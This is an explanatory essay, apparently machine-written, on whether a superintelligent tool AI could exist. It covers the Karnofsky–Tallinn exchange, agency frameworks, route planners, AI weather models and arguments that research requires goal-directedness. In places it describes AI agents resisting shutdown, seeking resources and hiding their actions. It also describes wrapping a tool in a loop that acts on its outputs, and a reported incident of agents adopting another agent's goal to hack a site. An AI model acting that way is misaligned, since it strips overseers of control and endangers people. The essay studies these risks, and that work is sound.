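# Is a superintelligent tool AI practically achievable?

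## What is a tool AI, and what would a superintelligent one have to do?

A tool AI is an AI system that gives people information or plans and leaves them to act. The usual example is a route planner, which finds the quickest way across a city while the driver decides whether to go. An AI agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards some outcome, adjusting to what happens on the way. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on how to halt such systems, distinguishes agents by their direct access to code, browsers and outside services, which lets them take actions that an ordinary chatbot could only describe. The LessWrong forum's reference wiki notes that "tool AI" generally means a system with broad, human-like ability, which people hope would provide the benefits of such intelligence without the dangers of letting it act alone.

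A superintelligent tool AI would be far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, including research, but would still only report its findings. People disagree about whether anyone could build one, because research seems to require choosing one's own steps, running experiments and working towards a result, none of which a tool AI does.

### Karnofsky's proposal

The idea of a tool AI came out of a charity review. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was reviewing the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small organisation that worked on the dangers of machines smarter than people. The institute expected a future AI to have a utility function, which scores every possible outcome, and to reshape the world to raise that score. On this view, safety depended on writing the right function. In May 2011 Karnofsky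 discussed this by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains the transcript and the six weeks of emails that followed.

Karnofsky's question on the phone was simple. If a computer can calculate how the world would respond to different actions, why not have it report the calculation and stop there? Tallinn answered that the calculating might itself be unsafe, since a powerful enough program could turn the whole planet into computing hardware to produce its answer or to test it. In the emails Karnofsky made the proposal concrete with a few lines of code for what the two men called the "Google Maps AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with at least human ability across the board). The program works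 like this:

1. It turns the user's request into a utility function.
2. It goes through a fixed list of possible actions, predicts the outcome of each one from a fixed body of data, and scores that outcome.
3. It keeps the action with the highest score and reports it, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and conditions that the user can explore.

In symbols, the program finds *a\** = argmax *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)) over all actions *a* on the list, where *D* is the data, *f* the prediction function and *U* the utility function. Then it prints *a\**. Karnofsky held that only *f* had to do anything that people and computers could not already do.

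Tallinn worried about *f*, which he called a rug with all the potential issues swept under it, because a function that predicts the whole world has to contain most of what makes a general intelligence hard to trust. He also pointed out that it would be easy to add a "master program", a loop that queries the tool for the best action, carries it out and repeats. His example was a loop that keeps requesting the best data packets to send over the internet to strip the atmosphere of oxygen. Karnofsky agreed that such a loop would probably be easy to write, and that the machine would be enormously dangerous if a greedy person controlled it, but he did not see why a careful owner would write the loop.

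A year later Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, reduced the code to two pairs of instructions. Both a tool and an agent first calculate which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given the data *D*. The agent then executes *A*, while the tool summarises the calculation for a user, including what *A* is, what it would cause along the way and which other actions score well. Programmers can choose what follows the calculation wherever they can write it as a distinct step, which Karnofsky claimed "most/all modern software" allows. Watson, the IBM machine that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers on air but could have listed its top candidates with their scores instead. Karnofsky added, with less confidence, that intelligence seems to consist of considering actions and scoring them before doing any of them.

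The claim is hard to fault for the software Karnofsky had in mind, but it depends on a guess about how general AI would arrive. In the 2011 emails, he expected people to work out how human prediction operates and then write the method down for better hardware. Learning general intelligence by trial and error looked infeasible to him because it seemed to require a perfect simulation of the real world. Today's language models are instead neural networks whose behaviour comes from training, and no programmer writes the line that computes *A*. Developers can still separate the last step by deciding whether an output goes to a screen or to a machine that carries it out. But they cannot tell from the code whether the calculation before that step is as harmless as Karnofsky's loop.

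Karnofsky's program is harmless in the fairly exact sense that its way of choosing what to report does not favor misleading the user. It selects a plan based on what would happen if someone carried it out, without considering what would happen as a result of the user reading the report. A program that chose its words for their effect on the reader would be an agent, even if it could act only by writing.

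### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In this literature, an oracle is a system that can only answer questions. Karnofsky complained that the institute's discussions of oracles always assumed an agent inside, either a hostile one that people hold captive in a box or one with a utility function so well designed that it would want to be helpful. His tool had no utility function driving it, so there was no agent to confine or make friendly. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, had already objected that even a system that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think.) "Oracle" describes only a system's output, while "tool" also means that no utility function drives the system.

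In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares four classes of AI: oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. Tallinn had quoted an early version of this scheme, without tools, to Karnofsky in May 2011. Katja Grace (2014) summarises the classes in *Superintelligence 15*, part of an online reading group on the book. An oracle only answers questions, and a pocket calculator is a superhuman oracle for arithmetic. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly towards very long-term goals. A tool is a system that its designers did not build to pursue goals.

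Bostrom's comparison favours the modest-looking types less than one might expect. He thought a genie more dangerous than an oracle, because anyone who wants to confine a genie tightly would do better to ask an oracle for blueprints. But a genie and a sovereign differ little, and each type could more or less emulate the others. For example, an oracle that knows which action is best would need little more to become a system that takes it. The four types therefore do not differ much in what they could ultimately do. Their ranking on safety is not obvious either, because an oracle or a genie gives great power to whoever commands it, and a sovereign might not.

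Grace noticed that the scheme also mixes how far a system acts on a set of preferences with how much say people keep in what it does. She proposed sorting systems by each property separately, which allows for an "autonomous tool" that runs by itself without pursuing a goal. Her example was a program that reads scientific papers all day and writes good popular books, without trying to get better at it or to bring anything about. She expected this to work only for the limited range of tasks where a designer can set the direction beforehand.

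### Goals, means of acting, and running unattended

When someone calls a system "only a tool", they may mean that it has no goals, that it has no means of acting, or that it does nothing unless a person is there to use it. A system can have one of these properties without the others, but people arguing about tool AI often slip from one meaning to another.

The most careful recent breakdown of agency comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and his non-profit laboratory LawZero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) and later *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divide agency into three components, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome in the world over another, all else being equal. Intelligence is the ability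 to learn, remember and reason from existing knowledge.

Chess can illustrate the differences between having intelligence, having goals, having affordances and operating unattended. A robot arm that makes whatever move an operator types in has affordances, but no preference about who wins and no understanding of the game. A crude program that looks one move ahead and captures the most valuable piece has a goal of sorts but very little intelligence, and if it can only print its move, it has almost no affordances. A neural network could be trained on millions of recorded games to estimate the chance that White wins from a given position. It may judge positions better than any grandmaster, yet it favours neither side and moves no pieces. If that network is left running overnight on an archive of old games, it also operates unattended, still without a goal.

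LawZero's list doesn't include that last property. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) calls it "independent operation" and treats it as a separate dimension from how rigid a system's preferences are and how persistently it pursues a goal. *The Law of Stop* describes a scale for it, from a tool that proposes an action for a person to approve, through systems that hand back control when something unexpected happens, to systems that run continuously unless a person steps in.

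Two difficulties remain with the division, one of which concerns affordances. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, and so has no affordances. But as they acknowledge, a system whose answers people read has some, because it can affect the world through its readers. A useful tool will therefore always have some affordances.

The definitions also differ on goals. Fornasiere and colleagues count a chess engine as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, whereas Karnofsky listed Rybka, a leading chess engine of the time, as an example of a tool. Karnofsky treats the target of the search as a setting that the user supplies, while LawZero's definition depends on whether anything in the system favours one result. The difference hardly matters in chess, where the preference concerns only the board, but it matters a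 good deal for a system whose search covers the real world. For such a system, "no goals of its own" has to mean that it does not choose its outputs for their effect on anything beyond the accuracy of the answer.

### Prediction training and outcome-based training

Where would a goal come from, if nobody wrote one in? Mostly from training, and there are two main kinds.

In prediction training, a developer adjusts a model to better predict a fixed body of data, which the model's outputs don't change. For a language model, the data is text. Given the beginning of a passage, the model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that did come next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the penalty smaller. After many repetitions, the model has learned much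 of what makes text predictable, including a lot about the world.

Outcome-based training is a form of reinforcement learning. The model makes an attempt, something scores the result, and the training program makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Formally, the aim is to maximise the expected sum of present and future rewards, *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ and so on, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A chess program trained on recorded games learns to predict the moves that people played. If it instead plays many games and receives a reward for each win, it learns to make winning moves, whether or not any person has played them. Because the reward depends on the results of the model's outputs, this training strengthens any tendency to steer towards the reward.

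LawZero's researchers regard a pure predictor of text as lacking goals, which would make it a natural candidate for a tool AI. But in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that a model which learns to imitate human writing also learns to imitate the drives of the people who wrote it, and that later training for the approval of human raters makes this worse. They call the result "learned implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that may not show in what the system states. Their remedy is consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of a model's deployed answers never influence which model gets selected. Commercial language models normally go through both imitation training and training for human approval, so calling such a model "just a predictor" describes only part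 of how it was made.

### Why people want one

People want tool AI mainly because they fear agents with the wrong goals. Nobody knows how to write down everything people care about, and a capable agent may follow its instructions literally in ways its makers would hate. Almost any goal also gives an agent reason to avoid being switched off, to gain resources and, while it is weaker than the people around it, to hide what it is doing. Bengio and colleagues argue that this could lead to human extinction. *Math for AI safety* (2026) cites a recent example from July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents took on the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The goal came from another AI agent, not a human. A system with no goals that takes no actions of its own would seem to avoid these dangers and could still help cure diseases. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*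 (2026) argues that tools are also preferable because agents that decide on people's behalf erode human autonomy, even when they decide well.

### What a superintelligent tool would have to deliver

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Google DeepMind, counts a system as superintelligent only if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The system must do this in virtually every field. AlphaFold does not qualify because it excels only at predicting protein structures.

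Their measure of intelligence also assumes agency. It is inspired by the Legg–Hutter score, which averages the reward an agent collects across every environment a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones. A system that only answers questions could do well in environments made up of questions but would do badly in many others. This measure therefore goes some way towards ruling out a superintelligent tool by definition. LawZero defines intelligence as learning and reasoning from knowledge, which leaves the question open. That definition fits better here because people want the tool for intellectual work.

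Suppose a laboratory asks a tool AI for a drug to halt a disease that no existing drug can treat. The tool first needs a plan for a problem nobody has solved. Karnofsky's program goes through a list of all possible actions, which works for planning a driving route. But no one can list the possible ways to find an unknown drug, or the obstacles to each, before the work begins. The tool would have to generate candidate approaches itself and repeatedly decide which lines of thought deserve more computing time.

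It would also have to choose experiments, because Karnofsky's *D* is fixed and may well not contain the fact that would settle the matter. Karnofsky answered that the tool can state which further data would help and why, and that people can collect it and gradually stop reviewing the steps that keep proving safe. Bengio and colleagues likewise hold that good probability estimates can be turned into experimental designs without an agent. However, the request has to come from outside the system. When two theories fit the evidence equally well, the system that Fornasiere and colleagues describe averages over both and has no drive to find out which is right.

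The plan will fail somewhere. The compound might turn out to poison the liver, for example, and the tool would have to work out what went wrong and propose something else, perhaps hundreds of times. Each answer may come from a system with no goals, but together the answers amount to pursuing the drug through repeated setbacks. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* counts this "goal persistence" as a dimension of agency. If the persistence comes from scientists who keep asking, the laboratory has a tool. But it may come from a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that repeatedly calls the model and decides what to do with its outputs. Bengio and colleagues say a user could turn a non-agentic system into an agent this way, even inadvertently, by repeatedly asking it what to do, carrying out the answer, and feeding back what happened.

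### Three senses of "achievable"

By the end of the 2011 emails, Tallinn agreed that the Google Maps AGI was possible, but he doubted that three conditions would all hold: the first general AI would take this form, it would make predictions without side effects, and nobody could use it to create another kind of AI. He put the chance of all three at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky thought general AI was most likely to take this form, because nearly all software already behaved that way. Much of their disagreement came from answering different questions, and "practically achievable" covers at least three of them.

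A superintelligent tool could surely exist in a trivial sense. A book that happened to contain the right answer to every research question would be one, and it would have no goals. It is harder to say whether a system that has to work out the answers could do so without any part of it choosing actions for the outcomes they bring.

Even if the design for a superintelligent tool AI is coherent, it may not be possible to train one by known methods. The only practical way to reach superhuman research ability may be to reward the system for results, which tends to produce goals. Whether that is so depends on data, computing power and the two kinds of training, and experiments can provide evidence about it.

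Whether people would keep it as a tool depends more on its owners, their competitors and the law than on the machine itself. The master program that Tallinn described is short, and a laboratory that waits for a person to read and approve each step will work more slowly than one that does not.

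## Why do route planners and other narrow tools work so well?

Karnofsky modeled his idea of a tool AI on Google Maps. A route planner like this finds better routes than almost any driver could, using a method simple enough to carry out by hand.

### How a route planner works

A route planner represents a city as a graph, meaning a set of junctions joined by roads, with a cost for each road. The cost is usually the number of minutes the road takes to drive. The planner has to find the cheapest chain of roads from the start to the destination, and a real city has far too many chains to check one by one. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced a way around this called A* (pronounced "A-star"). The algorithm gives every partial route a score

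*f* = *g* + *h*,

where *g* is the cost of the route so far and *h* is an estimate of the cost remaining. It repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest score, and it stops when the lowest-scoring route ends at the destination.

Suppose someone wants to drive from home to a station, with three junctions, A, B and C, in between. The drive takes 4 minutes from home to A, 3 from home to B, 4 from A to C, 8 from A directly to the station, 8 from B to C, and 3 from C to the station. For *h*, the program can use the straight-line distance to the station, since no road is shorter than that. If nobody drives faster than a kilometre a minute, the drive takes at least as many minutes as there are kilometres in that distance. In a straight line, A is 5 km from the station, B is 9 km and C is 2 km.

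| Step | Route the program extends | New routes and their scores (*g* + *h*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home | Home–A: 4 + 5 = 9. Home–B: 3 + 9 = 12 |
| 2 | Home–A | Home–A–Station: 12 + 0 = 12. Home–A–C: 8 + 2 = 10 |
| 3 | Home–A–C | Home–A–C–Station: 11 + 0 = 11 |
| 4 | None | The lowest score, 11, belongs to a route that ends at the station, so the program stops |

After step 2 the program has a 12-minute route to the station. It continues because the route through C has a score of 10 and might be quicker, and it is. The program never explores the roads beyond B, although B is the quickest junction to reach from home, because any route through B must take at least 12 minutes. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that, on any such map, A* returns a quickest route as long as *h* never exceeds the true remaining travel time.

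No route on this map is better than the one the program prints, so it optimises as strongly as anything could. But none of its scores depends on whether anyone drives the route. If the driver stays at home, the answer is still 11 minutes. If the driver ignores the advice and turns towards B, the app repeats the calculation from the new position, and the ignored advice doesn't affect the new scores. Computer scientists call A* "goal-directed" (for example, in *Route Planning in Transportation Networks*, Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015), but they mean only that the search favours roads leading towards the destination. The "goal" is a point on the map, and the program does nothing to get anyone there.

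Commercial planners need a faster method, because straight-line distance is a poor guide to driving time on real roads. Bast and colleagues compared methods on a map of Western Europe with 18 million junctions. Dijkstra's algorithm, which is A* with *h* set to zero, examined 9.3 million junctions for an average query and took 2.2 seconds. Another method spent five minutes beforehand adding shortcuts that skip unimportant junctions. It then examined 280 junctions per query and took about a ten-thousandth of a second. Both methods find exactly the shortest route.

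### What makes the problem easy

Route planning suits a machine partly because the possible moves are known. At every junction, the map lists each road out and its length. Bast and colleagues calculated that a computer with a little over a petabyte of memory (about a million gigabytes) could store the shortest distance between every pair of junctions in Western Europe and look up whichever one it needed.

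People determine what a route planner minimizes. Someone at a mapping company decided that minutes matter, and a driver can ask to avoid tolls. Google has also estimated what drivers care about from the trips they take, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that would explain people's choices. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports that the share of recommended routes that exactly matched the driver's own rose from 42.8% to 49.6% worldwide. Google does this learning in advance and stores one number for each road, and an ordinary search then finds the route with the lowest total. About half the routes still don't match, so the numbers capture people's preferences only roughly, but a driver who dislikes a route can take another.

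The planner's model of the world also stays fixed while it searches. Data on traffic jams and closures comes from outside and changes only the numbers on the map. The planner never has to infer that an unrecorded road exists, or that junctions and roads are the wrong way to describe the problem.

Finally, an answer is easy to check. Anyone can add up the minutes on a route, and the driver finds out within hours whether the predicted time was right.

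### Chess, proteins and hurricanes

A chess engine used for analysis fits these conditions even better than a route planner. The rules define every legal move and what counts as a win, and nothing is hidden or left to chance. The engine shows its preferred move with a score, and the person decides what to do with it.

Engines have long been better than people at chess. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the history of "advanced chess", in which people and engines play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, the engine did most of the playing, and people picked among its suggestions. From about 2007, more and more games were decided by human errors that the opposing engine could exploit, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The people on these teams now mostly prepare openings.

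Karnofsky expected a tool to show its reasoning, but a chess engine can't do so in a form that people can use. Yudkowsky raised this problem in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). If Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, recommended a pawn move, the full reason would be a tree of billions of move sequences, with a rough score at the end of each. Players can't check a tree that size, so they trust engines based on their record of wins.

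Yudkowsky's other example was a protein, a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. If a machine proposes a chain that will fold into a cure for cancer, people cannot confirm the folding by thinking about it. They cannot check the predictions of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, that way either, but it is still useful. AlphaFold doesn't choose moves, but the form of its answer, a position in space for each atom, is known in advance. It learned from an archive of structures that laboratories had measured over decades, and the physics of folding does not change. In 2020 an earlier version, AlphaFold 2, entered a contest whose organisers held back newly measured structures and compared them with the entries. Most of its predictions came close to the accuracy of a laboratory measurement.

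The contest made it easy to judge AlphaFold as a method, but checking its prediction for a protein nobody has measured still takes an experiment. A biologist who skips the experiment is relying on AlphaFold's record with similar proteins. When people can't check a tool's answers individually, they therefore need many similar questions with known answers to judge it.

Weather forecasting has such a supply, and new answers arrive every day. Traditional models use supercomputers to solve the equations of the atmosphere, which takes hours. Newer AI models are neural networks that learn from past records how weather develops, and they produce a forecast in minutes. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), most of them depend on a single reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

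Narrow tools get very good results in hurricane forecasting. In October 2025 Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, compared forecasts for the 13 Atlantic storms that had formed so far that season. In his preliminary figures, reported in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025), Google DeepMind's five-day forecasts misplaced the storm by an average of 165 nautical miles (about 305 km), compared with 360 for the main American physics model. DeepMind's model also beat the official forecasts, which human experts write. The comparison left out ECMWF's physics model, which was historically at least as accurate as the official forecasts. But James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, later analyzed the whole season and found that DeepMind's model beat all other computer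 models for both track and intensity, as reported in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025).

A DeepMind paper from August 2026 put the average gain at about one day, making a three-day forecast as accurate as a two-day forecast used to be (The Straits Times, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). In October 2026, conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would hit southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's forecast landfall in the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore. The gains extend beyond hurricanes and beyond DeepMind. ECMWF found that its own AI system, which produces a range of possible forecasts, improved on the equivalent physics system by up to 25%. ECMWF has run a second version since May 2026.

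Forecasters don't know why these models are right. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist in Miami, calls them a "black box" in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), and McNoldy admits he is somewhat uncomfortable with that. The Hurricane Center still blends several models, partly because any single one can change its forecast sharply from one run to the next. Even so, its staff based their forecasts for Isaias largely on DeepMind's model, which they had watched perform for a little over a year, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*.

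### When many drivers take the same advice

A route planner's advice affects the traffic it predicts, whereas a hurricane forecast doesn't affect the hurricane. The planner predicts how long each road will take and recommends the quickest route. One driver who follows the advice hardly changes travel times, but thousands can make the prediction wrong. Branwen points out that the whole purpose of such a tool is for people to act on its advice.

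In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that drivers who each pick their own quickest route can all end up worse off when a new road opens. HEGL's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* gives the usual example, in which 4,000 drivers travel from the same start to the same end, through either A or B. The roads from the start to A and from B to the end are narrow, and each takes *T*/100 minutes when *T* drivers use it. The roads from A to the end and from the start to B are wide, and each always takes 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

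Now the city opens a shortcut from A to B that takes no time at all. Even with every driver on it, the narrow road to A takes only 40 minutes, compared with 45 for the road to B, so everyone drives to A first. By the same reasoning, everyone then takes the shortcut and the narrow road from B. The trip takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who goes back to an old route needs 85 minutes, so nobody switches. A planner that finds each driver's quickest route would correctly recommend the shortcut to all 4,000 drivers, even though each of them would save 15 minutes if the city closed it.

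In Braess's original network of six vehicles, adding a route raised each vehicle's travel time from 83 to 92. *The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020) explains that the effect appears there only when demand is between about 2.6 and 8.9 vehicles. With less traffic the new route is better, and with more traffic nobody uses it. The paper also gives apparent real cases, such as a new street in Stuttgart that made congestion worse until the authorities closed it. Such cases are hard to verify because nobody controls how many people decide to drive.

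Navigation apps help drivers find the quickest route for themselves, which is the behaviour that Braess assumed. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, raising the share of drivers who follow an app from zero to 100% in steps of ten. At full use, traffic covered up to 14% fewer road segments than when nobody followed an app. The effect on emissions varied. In heavy traffic in Milan, Google Maps and TomTom cut carbon dioxide by 19–22% when everyone used them. In Rome the benefits peaked at between 20% and 70% use, depending on the service, and heavy use of Bing Maps raised emissions by as much as 9.1% above the level with no app. The simulated apps used typical traffic instead of live conditions, so real ones may spread drivers out better. Google researchers Li, McAfee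 and colleagues simulated Salt Lake City and found that Google Maps users saved an average of 6.5% of their travel time.

Google has also used its planner to change traffic deliberately. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in ten American cities. Engineers picked about 100 congested stretches of road in each city and, on some days, raised their cost in the algorithm so that it favoured other routes with similar travel times. This altered fewer than 2% of trips, and traffic on the chosen stretches sped up by about 2%. Google pursued its own goal through drivers who had only asked for directions, although the planner itself had no more of a goal than before. Costs that "come from people" may therefore come from someone other than the person using the tool.

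### What changes in open research

A* needs a starting point, a rule that lists the next moves with their costs, and a way to recognise the destination. Some intellectual work fits this description. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael included mechanical theorem-proving among their examples, since the rules of logic list the permitted steps and a program can recognise a finished proof. The search for a drug against an untreatable disease has no such list of steps, and it has no reliable *h* either, because nobody can tell how far an unsolved problem is from its solution. (Even a Rubik's cube, with known moves and exact costs, has no simple formula for the distance remaining.)

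In research, the model of the world changes, because correcting it is often the purpose of the work. A failed trial may show that the disease has a different cause than everyone assumed, which changes what is sensible to try next. AlphaFold and the hurricane models came after people had done much of this work. Laboratories had already measured the protein structures. Dan Brown of the Hurricane Center told The Straits Times that physics-based models had provided the baseline from which the AI models learned.

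People in a laboratory can still supply the aim, which is to stop the disease. But they may need years of trials to find out whether a proposed treatment works. The Hurricane Center could check the forecasts from DeepMind's model against dozens of storms, each within days, before relying on it for Isaias. A laboratory testing a tool's proposed treatments might have only a handful of results after a decade.

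## Does research-level planning require a system that pursues goals?

Research-level planning means planning towards a result that nobody knows how to reach, past obstacles that nobody can list beforehand. Several researchers think that no system could do this without pursuing goals, which would rule out a superintelligent tool AI from the start. Their argument grew up between 2012 and 2025 and runs roughly like this:

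1. A planner that finds better plans than humanity has found must do original research.
2. People can describe the result they want from research, but not the steps that lead to it.
3. The obstacles are too many and too new for anyone to store a response to each, so the system must work out its responses as it goes.
4. It can do that only by choosing actions because they lead to the intended result, which makes it goal-directed.
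5. A system that does this well enough for research will hold a goal of its own and pursue it against resistance, including resistance from people.

Most critics accept that some research fits the first three claims. They dispute whether choosing actions for their results amounts to having a goal, and whether a system that pursues a goal in one task would carry it over to the next.

### The Rubik's Cube

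Karnofsky imagined a tool AI that predicted things the way humans do, but on faster hardware. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to explain why this would not be enough. The Cube has about 43 quintillion positions, but every turn has an exact result and anyone can count the turns in a solution. It still took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. People found these solutions by studying the structure of the puzzle and writing software that plans in a way human brains do not, rather than by looking at a cube and thinking ahead. To beat humanity's best solutions, a machine would have to do original computer science and write its own code.

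This is a good reason to doubt that planning is a single ability that better hardware can speed up, but it has less to do with goals. The program that came out of those 30 years is as much a tool as a route planner is. It takes a position and prints a list of turns, and nothing in it depends on whether anyone makes them. The persistence came from the people who worked on the problem for decades. Yudkowsky's example doesn't settle whether a machine could supply the new mathematics without being persistent itself.

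When A* is too slow, programmers can multiply the estimate *h* by a weight *w* above 1, so that *f* = *g* + *wh*. The search usually finishes sooner, but the route may be up to *w* times as long as the best one. Many routes may meet that standard, and which of them the program prints depends on how it searches. Yudkowsky argued that the same would always be true of a planner for open research. Many plans might satisfy a request to stop a disease, and the planner would print whichever good one its search found most easily.

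### Tasks that people can define only by their result

Barnett and Gillen, who work on AI alignment, the study of how to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, make the fullest version of the argument in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024). They consider work on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which took three years, or a cure for cancer, which has already occupied thousands of people for decades. They call such tasks hard, meaning that only a tiny share of possible sequences of actions would succeed, the obstacles are new and require many different skills, and people have to describe the task by its result.

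A researcher trying to cure cancer is like a cook without a recipe, who knows the desired result but not the steps. The result might be that a treatment removes every cancer cell from a patient's body and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed, but that description doesn't provide a procedure. The researcher may need to find a route that avoids a skill they lack, or decide which data in a muddled debate are real before choosing the next experiment.

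Some research tasks can be defined without reference to the future of the world. A mathematician can write down exactly what counts as a proof, and a checker can test each candidate against that definition. In the discussion that followed the 2024 report, Gillen accepted this for formal proofs and chess. Gillen also allowed that a definition of a cancer cure that never mentions future patients might exist, but thought it would be complicated, and no designer knows it. So the claim that only a result can define the task holds for much of laboratory science and engineering but fails for a good part of mathematics, and a superintelligent tool would have to do both kinds of research.

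### Storing responses or working them out

Suppose that a project has 10 stages and that any of 20 obstacles can come up at each. If the right response depends on everything that has happened so far, a system that prepares its responses in advance needs one for every possible history:

20 + 20² + … + 20¹⁰ ≈ 10.8 trillion.

At one second per response, preparing the responses in advance would take about 340,000 years. A system that works out what to do as each obstacle arises needs only 10 responses.

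The total depends heavily on the assumption that the right response to an obstacle depends on earlier obstacles. If it never did, 10 × 20 = 200 prepared responses would be enough, and they would fit in a handbook. In research, it usually does. For example, what a laboratory should do about a compound that poisons the liver depends on which compounds it has already tried and why they failed. Both totals also assume that somebody can list the 20 obstacles. Barnett and Gillen point out that stored responses don't help with an entirely new class of obstacle, but a system that has stored the intended result can try to understand the obstacle and find a way around it.

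Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied similar reasoning to plans. A complete plan for a series of biology experiments would have to branch on every possible result, which would make it enormous unless it contained a reasoner to decide what to do next. A tool AI therefore can't print the whole plan for a cure. It can print the next few steps, and then people have to report the results before it can print more. One reader didn't see this as a problem, because people can ask at each point which action would now be best, and asking many times seemed to have much the same properties as asking once.

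Some planning falls between a stored response and a search that starts from the result. An experienced chemist often knows what to try next without thinking about the eventual cure, and a neural network might rely largely on similar rules of thumb. Barnett and Gillen's claim is about how such a network behaves. They don't claim to know what goes on inside it, which they expect to be a mess. They argue that the more varied the obstacles, the harder it is to write a rule that works without referring to the result, so a system that overcomes them will look from the outside as if it chooses actions for their results. This is plausible as a tendency, but they don't quantify how far good rules of thumb can go.

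### Choosing actions for their results

Barnett and Gillen define a consequentialist goal by what its success depends on. Let *A* stand for the system's early actions, *S* for the state of the world some time later, and *G* for whether the system has achieved the goal. In symbols, the goal is consequentialist if

P(*G* | *S*, *A*) = P(*G* | *S*).

Whether a system has met a goal depends only on the outcome, not on how the system reached it. If the goal is a healthy patient, it doesn't matter which drug cured them. A constraint applies to the actions themselves, so if a doctor must ask for consent, the patient's later health has no bearing on whether the doctor complied.

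Real systems would combine constraints with goals, as chess combines rules about legal moves with the goal of checkmate. But Barnett and Gillen think that goals drive most of the problem-solving and that simple constraints fail under pressure. For example, a system with a rule against false statements can still mislead people by choosing which true things to tell them. A more robust rule would forbid making the listener's beliefs less accurate, but that rule, like a goal, is about results.

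The claim is that research requires a system that can handle a great deal of disturbance, but not a perfect planner. A walking robot may recover from a gentle poke but not from a fall, and AI systems likewise differ in how much disturbance they can handle.

Gillen once believed the opposite, and said so in a public talk to people learning about alignment. On that view, the danger in a language model comes from reinforcement learning, while a model that has only learned to imitate text has no goals that could go wrong. Developers could therefore build superhuman helpers from such models with a little extra training. Gillen still thinks this was about right for the models of the time, but that it was a mistake to assume it would remain true of a language model able to do research. Such a model would need to represent why certain actions lead to certain results and choose actions on that basis,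 or the first new obstacle would stop it.

Gillen also gave up the idea that the danger grows with the amount of reinforcement learning. If research requires goal-directedness, then any model that can do research is goal-directed, however it was trained. The inference is valid, but its conclusion depends entirely on that premise. It also leaves out evidence about training methods, which would ordinarily help to settle whether a model is goal-directed.

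Yudkowsky and Soares made the case for general readers in "Learning to Want", the third chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that once developers make AIs capable enough, those AIs will usually end up wanting things, a thesis restated in the book's online *Resources for Chapter 3*. By "want" they mean that a system reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes and adapts when circumstances change, with or without feelings. Soares had used the word this way earlier, in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might reasonably start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

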